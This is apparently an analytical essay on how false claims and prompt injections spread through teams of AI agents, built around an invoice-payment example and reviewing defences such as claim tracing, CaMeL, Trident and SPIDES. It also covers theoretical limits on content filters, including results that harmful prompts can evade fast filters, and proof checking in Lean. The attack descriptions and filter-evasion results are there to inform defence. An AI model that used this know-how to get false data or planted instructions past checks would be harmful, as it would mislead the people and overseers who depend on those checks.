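The reader's results on the 10,000 ordinary invoices would be a poor reason to trust it with an email written to deceive it, because those invoices don't test how it handles deception. A second model may correct a misread €12,500 by rereading the invoice, but it can't establish who owns a bank account by rereading the attacker's email. Romanchuk and Bondar's objection is strongest where the answer depends on a fact none of the models can access.

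Their classification of tools also has a gap. If the reader saves the attacker's account number in the supplier database and the planner looks it up a week later, the false number comes back with the highest standing, because a database query counts as an observation. Classifying the tool is not enough if nobody records where its data came from.

The planner would see the same word, "verified", whether the tool had phoned the supplier or reread the attacker's email. The form of the message doesn't show whether the word is true, which depends on who owns the account, or whether it does any harm, which depends on whether the planner pays because of it.

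## How a false claim spreads between AI services

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed single false claims through teams of AI agents and counted the agents that came to rely on them. By their definition, an agent *adopts* a claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it. For example, a planner that receives a false figure of €12,500 adopts it by asking a manager to approve an unusually large payment, even if the request never mentions the figure. Writing "the reader reports €12,500, but the order says €1,250" would repeat the figure without adopting it. Their count was slightly broader than the definition because it also included agents that repeated the claim without rejecting it.

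The researchers used six common frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents in each team. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents had adopted the claim after each step. In two frameworks the agents worked in a chain, and the claim spread one agent at a time. In two others a coordinator exchanged messages with each worker, and the claim spread to the whole team once the coordinator adopted it. In the last two all agents read one shared conversation, and the claim reached nearly everyone within three steps. By the end, every agent had adopted the claim in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2 percent had in the sixth. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

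These figures probably overstate the risk from an ordinary mistake, because the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which agents normally treat as authoritative. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that started with a worker reached only 9.7 percent of agents in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. In another experiment, falsehoods usually spread if they were fitted to the workflow, but mostly failed to spread if they were plainly inserted.

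Xie and colleagues also argue that teams become harder to correct over time. When a correction came at the second step, the agents had already done an average of 1.0 rounds of work based on the false claim. When it came at the sixth step, they had done an average of 3.9. But these figures measure how much faulty work had accumulated before the correction, not whether the agents accepted the correction.

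### The spread model and its threshold

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those for infectious diseases. It has two rates. The *adoption probability* β is the chance that an agent which has adopted the claim passes it on to a given reader of its output in one round. The *recovery rate* δ is the share of existing adoption that disappears each round, because agents correct themselves, check outside sources or forget. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

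*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) *f*ᵢ(*t*), where *f*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*)).

The first term is the adoption that survives from the previous round. The second is new adoption by an agent that had not yet adopted the claim. The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on, assuming that these chances are independent.

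Early on, when adoption is rare, *f*ᵢ is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. The whole system then grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. A is a table that records which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is its *spectral radius*, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Roughly, the number of different routes that a message can take through the network is multiplied by ρ(A) with each extra hand-off. Adoption grows early on if the factor is above 1, which means

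βρ(A) > δ.

In a team of four agents that all read each other, ρ(A) is 3. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for fully connected teams, so βρ(A) is 1.11, far above δ, and the growth factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A) = 2.085. If one agent starts with the claim, the full formula gives about 2.1 adopters after one round, 3.0 after two and 3.6 after three. Growth slows because fewer agents are left to adopt the claim.

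The fitted rates come from an experiment in which five agents exchanged messages for five rounds and the researchers counted how many outputs contained an exact copy of a random codeword. So 0.37 measures how readily agents copy a meaningless string, not how readily they believe a claim. The researchers also adjusted two numbers to match only four points on a curve, which made a close fit easier to achieve. When they fitted the model to the spread of actual false claims, the typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword.

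The threshold also excludes very little. With δ at 0.025, a fully connected team of four meets the condition whenever β is above about 0.008. Xie and colleagues call their threshold indicator a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

### One-way chains

The invoice system is a one-way chain from reader to planner to payment. No message returns to a service that has already handled it, so the spectral radius is 0 and the condition can never hold. The threshold concerns only claims that multiply as messages recirculate. A claim can still do damage in a single pass, for example if a misread €12,500 reaches the bank.

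The codeword experiment included a one-way chain of five agents, and the codeword reached 92 percent of them. Xie and colleagues fitted the full formula, which works without the threshold, to this chain and got a β of 0.92. When they added a 30 percent chance of a return link between each pair of neighbours, the share reached was lower, at 82.3 percent, so possible recirculation did not visibly help the codeword spread.

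Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives a natural estimate of how likely an error is to survive a single pass. If each hand-off passes on the error with probability 0.92, the error survives the two hand-offs from reader to payment with probability 0.92², or about 85 percent.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a general method of this kind. They treat every call to a model as a separate point, so even a discussion with a fixed number of rounds becomes a one-way network. They run the same task with and without an error and measure how much the change in each agent's input alters its output. They multiply these responses along each path and add the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a change in the reader's record carries through to the planner's decision, and 80 percent of that carries through to the payment. This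 path contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the payment service also received the reader's record directly, that second path would add its own contribution.

This predicted fairly well which set-ups would be most sensitive to an error. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured sensitivity was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. The predicted sizes were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also carries risk estimates forward from agent to agent. In sequential systems, tracking risk over several steps improved the detection of wrong outputs by only 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

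### When later agents correct an error

Agents do not always accept a false claim they receive. Yu and colleagues tested six kinds of agent teams on questions that required facts from several documents. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The shared error did not need to spread, because every agent read it directly. When the error was in one agent's input, the others still had the correct input, which probably explains why accuracy fell so little. In the experiment with the outdated notice, by contrast, the other agents may have had nothing to compare the notice with.

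In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors usually shrank along a chain of models. In each of 500 runs, two or three models took turns writing about a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a revised answer. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support from the evidence. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

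They also followed individual claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35.2 percent of them and weakened another 19.4 percent, while 21.3 percent stayed false and 7.3 percent got worse. It deleted 11.4 percent, which lowers the error score without correcting anything. A further 3.8 percent had been correct until the next model distorted or removed them. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the chain, compared with 0.792 for a single model answering alone. So the chain produced fewer unsupported claims but slightly less accurate answers.

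Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The averages for each model show that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these runs, and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last in the chains of three. Jamshidi and colleagues tested other orders separately. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, and the final score was 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote last, so seeing earlier answers seems to have helped. But the scores were lower still, at 0.263 and 0.271, when LLaMA-3-70B wrote last.

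The topics also made correction easier. A model can correct a mistake about photosynthesis because it learned the subject in training, but the planner's training didn't cover what a particular supplier charged last Tuesday.

Agents can also persuade each other to abandon correct answers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls a related danger *conformity bias*, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026), two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions, read each other's reasoning and answered again. On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed 1 from right to wrong. On networking questions, Gemma-2 corrected 5 and changed 6 from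 right to wrong.

Across all three subjects, Phi-3 corrected 37 answers and changed 6 from right to wrong, while Gemma-2, which started out more accurate, corrected 14 and changed 10 from right to wrong. Exchanging reasoning therefore helped the weaker model much more. Sakib and Das also propose measuring how much the two models' reasoning differs and using that as a warning before an answer is sent. They report how many answers changed but do not test whether this warning works.

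Access to the right information is not enough if an agent ignores it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors that arose naturally in 95 failed runs. The typical error passed through five recorded hand-offs before its effects were visible. Often an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and one of the two acted on it. In one system, Magentic-One, 90 percent of the runs contained evidence against the error that the agents did not use. Misread observations went a median of 8.5 steps before they surfaced, compared with 5 for invented facts. This is worrying for the invoice system, where the most common error is a misread figure. But because all 95 runs failed, they cannot show how often agents catch such errors in time.

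### Does the structure of the team matter?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. It reports an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for teams whose members work independently, 7.8 for teams whose members debate each other, 5.1 for teams that combine a central coordinator with direct exchanges between members, and 4.4 for teams with only a central coordinator.

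The independent agents never exchanged messages, so these numbers are not rates at which errors spread from one agent to another. Each agent sent its work to a final step that joined the results without checking them, and 17.2 reflects those unchecked errors. Kim and colleagues estimate the factor from the amount of text in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not as a count of errors.

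The differences in results were much smaller. Kim and colleagues reported that teams failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. On average, a single agent succeeded at 46.6 percent of tasks, an independent team at 37.0 percent and a team with a coordinator at 46.3 percent. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor by itself was no longer statistically significantly related to performance.

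The paper's breakdown of errors is more useful for understanding how false claims spread. A coordinator reduced the share of errors in which an agent left out an earlier fact from between 15.8 and 25.2 percent for single agents to 8.3 percent. Accumulated numerical errors, such as mistakes in rounding or units, fell only from between 20.9 and 24.1 percent to 18.3 percent, and they rose to 26.4 percent in the combined design. A coordinator can detect an omission by comparing a worker's answer with the others, but it may miss a plausible wrong number.

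A coordinator can therefore catch errors, but Xie and colleagues found that it can also broadcast its own errors to all the others. Similarly, the planner can compare the reader's figure with the order, but if it adopts a wrong figure, the payment service has no other source.

### Tracing claims and sending them back

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that checks the messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record also includes where each claim came from and which other claims it supports or contradicts. The defence accepts claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it, a step Xie and colleagues call *rollback*. After a fixed number of attempts,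 the defence removes any claim that still contradicts the record and delivers the rest of the message.

Many claims neither follow from the confirmed record nor contradict it. The least strict setting passes these claims on with a warning label and does not add them to the confirmed record. The strictest setting first checks each one against outside evidence. In the invoice system, the defence would send back a record for €12,500 because it contradicts the confirmed order for €1,250. A stranger's bank account would contradict the confirmed record only if the supplier's usual account was already there. Otherwise, the least strict setting would pass it on with a label.

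In tests on three frameworks, the defence kept the false claim out of the final product in an average of 89 percent of runs on the least resource-intensive setting and 94 percent on the strictest. When agents only reviewed their own work, the figure was 32 percent. The averages include plainly inserted falsehoods, which rarely spread even without the defence. Excluding those, the defence succeeded in 86 to 93 percent of runs, depending on the setting, and in 58 percent in the worst single combination.

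A defence can also block a false claim by preventing the work from being completed. One alternative replaced any message it judged unsafe with a placeholder. This kept the false claim out of the final product in 79 percent of runs, but only 11 percent of runs produced a usable result without the claim, compared with 88 to 93 percent with claim tracing. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 21,000 for the setting that used the fewest and 13,000 for self-review.

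Xie and colleagues then removed parts of the strictest version to see which mattered. Without any defence, 2.2 percent of runs ended free of the false claim. Detection without rollback or removal of claims raised this to only 3.1 percent in this test, while using almost five times as many tokens. When they kept blocking but judged whole messages instead of individual claims, the figure was 40 percent, with large differences between runs.

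According to the spread model, even the complete defence slowed the spread rather than ending it. In a fully connected team of four, the setting with the least overhead reduced the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of agents that had adopted the claim by the end fell from 76 to 17 percent. But the fitted δ fell to 0, so βρ(A), at 0.15, was still above δ. At that rate, adoption would double about every five rounds until few agents were left to adopt the claim. The runs may have ended before the claim could spread further.

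### Known answers and older models

The studies agree that a message can carry an error into another agent's work, and that the outcome depends heavily on what the receiver can compare the message with. The rates at which errors survived differ between studies, largely because the receivers had different things to compare, so they are a poor guide to how often errors would survive in any particular company's system.

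The researchers already knew the answers to most of the tasks, which let them count errors but also made correction easier than in ordinary work. The claim-tracing defence, for example, used a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built. A company that receives a new supplier's first invoice may have no record to check it against. Most of the runs were also short, so they cannot show what happens when a false account number stays in a supplier file for months and several services read it.

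Many of the models were small, or old by late 2026. Sakib and Das used Phi-3 and Gemma-2, which date from 2024, and the newest models that Kim and colleagues tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The large differences between models in *LaunderBench* suggest that better models may well adopt fewer false claims. But in tests by Yu and colleagues, even the largest model, with 122 billion parameters, lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when all the agents received the same error. That model had the highest accuracy in every kind of team when the input was correct.

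## Why a boundary that ignores content cannot stop semantic errors

The claim-tracing defence has to read messages in order to judge them, which a partitioning kernel never does. The kernel checks which partition is sending and over which channel. It may also check a message's format, its size and when it arrives. These checks cannot reliably stop semantic errors, and the argument for this has three premises:

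1. What the receiver should do depends on what the sender's message says.
2. The boundary passes or blocks a message only on the basis of its sender, channel, format, size and timing.
3. A true message and a false one can be the same in all five respects.

The boundary then has to treat the true message and the false one alike. If it passes both, the error reaches the receiver, and if it blocks both, the receiver lacks the true message it needs to do the task.

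Let *a*(*m*) denote the five properties of a message *m*. The boundary's decision depends only on *a*(*m*), so if *a*(*m*) = *a*(*m*′), it either passes both messages or blocks both. A more complex rule would have the same limit because it would still depend only on those five properties.

In the misread invoice example, the record comes from the same sender, over the same channel, at the expected time and with every field filled in, whether the reader reports the correct €1,250 or the wrong €12,500. If the format reserves the same space for every amount, the two records are also the same size. A boundary that passes both lets the company overpay, and one that blocks both leaves the supplier unpaid. A rule against five-digit amounts would not solve this, because the next invoice may really be for €12,500.

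A boundary that ignores content can still stop some errors if they correlate with something it can measure, such as processing time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are false, and that 5 of those 10 are among the 100 records that took the reader longest to produce, perhaps because the scans were poor. Holding back those 100 would stop 5 errors but delay 95 correct records, and the other 5 errors would still get through.

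### Boundaries in use

Many boundaries around today's AI services ignore content. *LACUNA* (2026) describes this limit in policy languages such as Amazon's Cedar, which restrict an agent to a fixed list of resources but cannot control how information flows inside an operation they permit. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentKernel* that a prompt injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system. They loosely compare this to a network filter that misses SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through an ordinary web form.

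The problem is older than language models. Rushby, in *Composition of Critical Properties*, a set of slides on building critical systems from components, warns about the "unintended consequences of intended interaction channels", particularly when there are faults or malice. The €12,500 payment is one such consequence. The reader's figures determined what the planner paid, which is how the company meant the system to work.

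*Trident* (2026), a design for protecting agents from prompt injection, starts from the same dilemma. In its example, a caterer emails an invoice with some further requests. If the agent reads the raw text, an attacker who wrote part of it may take control of the agent, but without the text the agent cannot know what to do.

Both outcomes appeared in tests with 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depended on the content of an email, file or similar source. An unprotected agent running GPT-4.1 did what the attacker wanted in 68.1 percent of attacked runs. CaMeL, an earlier defence, writes its whole plan before it reads any outside data, and it evaluates data by its source, not by whether it is true. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but with the same model it completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs it refused an action that contained nothing from the attacker, because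 the action depended on untrusted data. In another 377, its data-extraction model failed.

Better models help with the first problem, since attacks on an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 12.9 percent of runs. They would probably help less with the refusals, which came from a fixed rule.

### Tasks that do not depend on the data

An agent can complete some tasks without reading what it handles. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by dividing tasks into *data-independent* and *data-dependent* ones.

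They treat a task *t* as a user's request, a list of tools, and a set *D* of possible states of the data that the tools work on. For each state *d* in *D*, ⟦*t*⟧*d* is the set of action sequences that would complete the task. Costa and colleagues leave out the steps in which the agent only consults its language model, which they mark ¬Query. The task is data-independent if

⋂ (⟦*t*⟧*d*)|¬Query ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over all *d* in *D*.

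A task is data-dependent unless at least one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, completes it whatever the data turns out to be.

One of their data-independent tasks is to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a chat message. The agent can plan both steps without knowing what the emails contain. A data-dependent task is to read the same three emails, check whether any contains a meeting request, and create a calendar event if so. An event is needed for only some mailboxes, so no single plan works for all of them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a similar kind of task as one where the action at step *t* depends on what the agent observed at step *t* − 1.

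Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, and found that most were data-independent. Data-dependent tasks made up 5 percent of the office tasks and 43.8 percent of the banking tasks. These figures may understate the share of data-dependent tasks in real work, because few benchmarks were designed to make an agent's plan depend on what it reads.

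So the premise that the right action depends on the message fails for many tasks, at least for the planner, the service that makes the plan. For example, the planner could tell the payment service to "pay the amount in the reader's record" without seeing the amount. Costa and colleagues' classification would treat this as the same action for €1,250 and €12,500, just as it treats forwarding three emails as the same action whatever they contain. If the planner never reads the invoice, text hidden in it could not change the plan.

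But the payment service would still pay the wrong amount. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when a separate model summarises emails and the planner forwards the summary without reading it. One of the emails could instruct the summarising model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the forwarded content itself to come from a trusted source, but that would block invoices because they come from outsiders.

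Passing data on unread therefore protects the service that forwards it, but whoever finally uses the data still depends on it being correct. If a service only files invoices in an archive, a false amount does no harm until somebody acts on it. The planner also usually has to do more than forward the invoice. It has to compare the invoice with the order and decide whether to pay, which is a data-dependent task.

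### Narrow channels

A strict format can rule out many false messages. If the amount field only accepts figures up to €5,000, the reader cannot output €12,500, and the worst overpayment on a €1,250 invoice is €3,750. The company would have to handle genuine invoices above the limit some other way.

A field's capacity is the standard measure of how much it can convey, and a field with *n* permitted values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, and a choice among three known suppliers carries about 1.58. An amount in whole cents, from one cent to €5,000, has 500,000 permitted values and carries about 18.9 bits. If exactly one value is correct, the other *n* − 1 are wrong but still fit the format, which for the amount field means 499,999 wrong values. Permitting fewer values reduces this number, but it reaches zero only when *n* is 1, and the field then carries 0 bits,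 so the receiver learns nothing from it.

Narrow fields are much better at keeping out instructions than at keeping out false data. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences for web-browsing agents. One of them, UCM, hides untrusted text from the main model. A second model reads the text and returns only restricted values, such as a whole number or a choice from a list. The tests included 50 attacks that planted instructions and six that planted false data the agent needed for its task. None of the planted instructions succeeded against UCM, even though the researchers assumed that any model that read them would obey. The false data succeeded in 43.3 to 63.3 percent of runs, depending on the model.

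Six attacks are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but they show that false data can get through a channel that keeps out instructions, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one. *Trident* also restricts and counts the bits that reach its planning model, but concedes that even one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits it.

SPIDES, the system that Zverev and colleagues built, stopped all six false-data attacks. It asked the user for approval when untrusted data might have influenced an important action. The tests assumed a user who could always tell safe requests from unsafe ones, so the perfect score depends on the user, who is outside the boundary, recognising the false data.

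### Receivers that protect themselves

An error can also get through the boundary without causing a failure. The planner can look up the order, see that it was for €1,250, and refuse to pay €12,500. The company then has semantic isolation, at least for this error, but the planner provides it by checking the message's content against the order.

The comparison still depends on the kernel, which keeps a faulty or manipulated reader from changing the order to match its own figure.

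The planner could go further and always pay the amount on the order, using the reader's record only as a sign that the bill has arrived. A false amount in the record would then do no harm. But if the supplier had correctly added €40 for delivery, the planner would ignore the charge and pay too little. Relying less on a message protects the receiver from errors in it, but also means using less of its correct information.

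Sometimes the receiver has to rely on the message itself. In the caterer example in *Trident*, the company has the caterer's bank account on file, so the agent doesn't need to take it from the email. But no trusted record contains the amount, so the agent has to accept the email's figure, up to a limit of $5,000.

### Why aircraft manage

Aircraft computers can also deliver a false value intact, yet airliners fly safely. Rushby relies on redundancy for such errors. Several sources supply the same value, and the receiver selects among them or takes a vote, which works only if the sources fail independently. He thinks very few people understand the difficulties, and cites accident and incident reports on the Predator drone and the Eclipse jet. The job is manageable because functions exchange mostly sensor readings and control data, over channels that the system's specification authorises in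 advance, and physics limits how the values can behave. In one example from Rushby's 1999 study, engine oil temperature changes by at most 1 percent of its range per second, so a receiver could treat a sudden jump as a fault. It could also compare a change in altitude with the aircraft's vertical speed.

Free text has no fixed range. *CBCL* (2026), a proposal for a restricted language between agents, describes the complexity of natural-language input as effectively unbounded. No law of physics limits how fast a supplier's prices can rise or how often it can change banks. The channels may not be fixed either. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, IBM researchers Steinder and Franke (2026) contrast conventional services, whose interactions engineers plan and validate, with agents that work out their interactions as they go, so nobody can validate them beforehand. They add that a natural-language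 message can reprogram the agent that receives it, a risk with no equivalent at the level of bytes. A wrong oil temperature may mislead an engine display, but it cannot give the display a new task.

The reader's record falls between these two cases. Its amount is a single number, which the planner can often compare with an order. But if the reader also passes on the supplier's explanation of why the bill is higher than the order, the planner has to judge free text, and the order will not show whether it is true.

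## What a boundary that reads content can and cannot check

A boundary that reads messages can stop errors that a partitioning kernel has to let through. A *checker* is a component on a channel that inspects each message and passes, changes or blocks it. The claim-tracing defence of Xie and colleagues is a checker that could block the false €12,500 by comparing it with the order. But some questions about a message have no reliable test, and many others require information that the message doesn't contain.

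### Rice's theorem

AI services can send each other code, and a checker may have to decide whether the code is safe to run. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no checker can do this for every program. The argument relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, in which a program's behaviour means the set of inputs it accepts. If some programs behave in a way the operator permits and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour is permitted.

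Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would delete the order database. Take any program Q that never touches the database, and write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, deletes the database. The checker's result for the new program would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

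The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but a checker can still be right about a particular program or a large class of them. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They think the difficulty persists in practice, and give the example of virus detection, where virus writers try to hide what their programs do. Most of the invoice system is unaffected, because comparing two figures doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

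Glukhov and colleagues proved a second result for messages of limited length. It assumes that the sender can recode any message with a reversible rule, which the receiver may know even if the checker does not. A forbidden message stays forbidden after recoding, because the receiver can recover it. Suppose the checker permits *x* and forbids *y*. Some reversible rule turns *y* into *x*, so *x* might be a recoded *y*, and the checker should have forbidden it too. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit every message or none.

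This result assumes that the receiver may share a secret with the sender. An ordinary planner has no such secret, so it reads "€1,250" only as an amount of money. The theorem would matter more if an attacker had manipulated both the reader and the planner.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that even a perfect checker of single messages can miss harm that several messages cause together. A checker that approves every payment below €5,000 would approve ten payments of €4,900 to the same account, unless it kept a running total.

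### Filters with less time than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that have to work faster than the model they protect. Their main theorem uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but which nobody can open without a long sequence of computing steps. Informally, it runs as follows:

For any source *G* of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model *M*′ and a second source *G*′ such that *G*′ runs about as fast as *G* and its prompts can make *M*′ produce harmful output. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than *M*′ can tell the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G*.

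The model has enough time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues also proved versions that cover any polynomial-time filter, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. In those versions, the attacker either shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key.

They then considered filters on a model's output. They showed that for every model *M*, there are a similar model *M*′ and a standard of harm such that *M*′ produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell apart from the outputs of *M*. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But they construct the standard of harm along with *M*′, and the filter cannot consult that standard.

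All these results depend on unproved assumptions that certain computations are hard. In 2026, AI systems refuted a different assumption of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that does not by itself break time-lock puzzles.

The main theorem establishes only that a suitable model *M*′ and second source *G*′ exist, and this limits it more than its assumptions do. Ball and colleagues constructed *M*′ for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people considered theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. That is a good reason not to trust a filter merely because nobody has beaten it yet, but it doesn't establish that the model a company actually uses has undetectable harmful prompts. The paper's general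 conclusion, that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, goes further than its theorems.

### Rejecting whatever the checker cannot verify

Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must never accept an unsafe program or reject a safe one. A checker can avoid the theorem's limit by accepting only programs it can verify are safe, though it will then reject many safe programs too.

Designers can reduce the number of good messages the boundary rejects by restricting what the sender may write. The planner could choose from a few commands, such as "pay invoice 17 in full on Friday", instead of sending the payment service a program. The commands would have no loops and no way to define new ones, so a checker could work out everything a command could do before the payment service carries it out. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a pre-approved set of inputs or outputs can work, but warn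 that it makes the model less useful.

Ball and colleagues likewise require their filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, since otherwise it could reject everything. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful outputs are easy to identify. So the theorems still allow for many checkers on narrow questions. If a company can automatically verify 900 of every 1,000 invoices, having a clerk check the other 100 may work well.

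### Evidence that the sender does not control

A checker can verify some claims from the message alone. If a record gives a net price of €1,000, tax of €250 and a total of €12,500, the checker can add the first two figures and find that the sum doesn't match the total. To verify a claim about the world, such as who owns the bank account, the checker needs evidence from outside the record that would be different if the claim were false.

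The sender can't be the only source of that evidence, because an attacker who controls the reader could make it report that it had confirmed the account. The supplier's file is better evidence, as long as the reader can't change it. Rereading the email with a second language model adds no such evidence, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

The reader can still be useful even though the planner has to look up the answer anyway, because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. To find the prime factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order, you would fail 23 times before reaching 89. If someone tells you that the factors are 89 and 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication, without having to trust them. Most computer scientists believe that a gap of this kind exists for a very wide class of problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Nobody has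 proved it, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 percent.

Suppose an invoice arrives without an order number and the company has 3,000 open orders. The reader searches them all and proposes order 2,216. The planner opens that order and compares the supplier, the goods and the amount. If the reader invented the match, the comparison will probably fail, and the planner will have wasted one lookup. If the reader instead claims that no order matches, the planner would have to repeat the search to check. One lookup also wouldn't reveal whether a different order matches better.

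### Proof checkers

Mathematical proofs are the best case for this kind of boundary. A proof may take decades to find, but a machine can confirm that each step follows from the earlier ones. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program at its core, checks every step against fixed rules.

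Lean's kernel rejects a proof with an invalid step whether a person made a mistake or a language model hallucinated, so the check doesn't depend on the model's honesty or training. The filters that Ball and colleagues studied had to find what was wrong with a message using less computing time than the model had. A proof checker only has to follow an argument that the sender has already written out in full, and it blocks anything sent without one.

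AI systems used this arrangement for very large results in November 2026. One was VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two similar formulas. For a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The conjecture was that no comparably quick method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

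Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof established that computing an *n*-by-*n* permanent needs circuits of size at least 2^Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)), which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. Both proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson thinks certify correctness well beyond the standard mathematicians normally demand of a journal article.

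The next day, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices therefore takes about *n*^2.25 operations, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8. Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that this contradicts the long-standing conjecture that computers can multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries.

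A proof checker is a program and could have a bug. One remedy is to run the same proof through separately written checkers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the matrix multiplication proof from its source files. Two checkers, one in C++ and one in Rust, each accepted all 95,910 of its declarations.

Machine checking also works on proofs too long for a person to check. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 200 days to read at one line a second without sleep.

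### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. For example, subtraction between natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 1,000 − 1,250 equals 0. Suppose a programmer wants a payment program to pay only bills that match the order, and writes the condition as "bill minus order equals 0" in natural numbers. Lean will accept a correct proof that the program obeys this condition, but a bill for €1,000 against an order for €1,250 also satisfies it, and the supplier ends up €250 short.

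Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes some care, because a theorem about every object of a certain kind is trivially true if no such object exists. The matrix multiplication release also includes a result about testing whether a list contains repeated items, but its Lean version covers only a special kind of network, not general Boolean circuits. Go Check Yourself added a Lean proof connecting these networks to general Boolean circuits, and constructed explicit circuits to make sure the statement was not trivially true.

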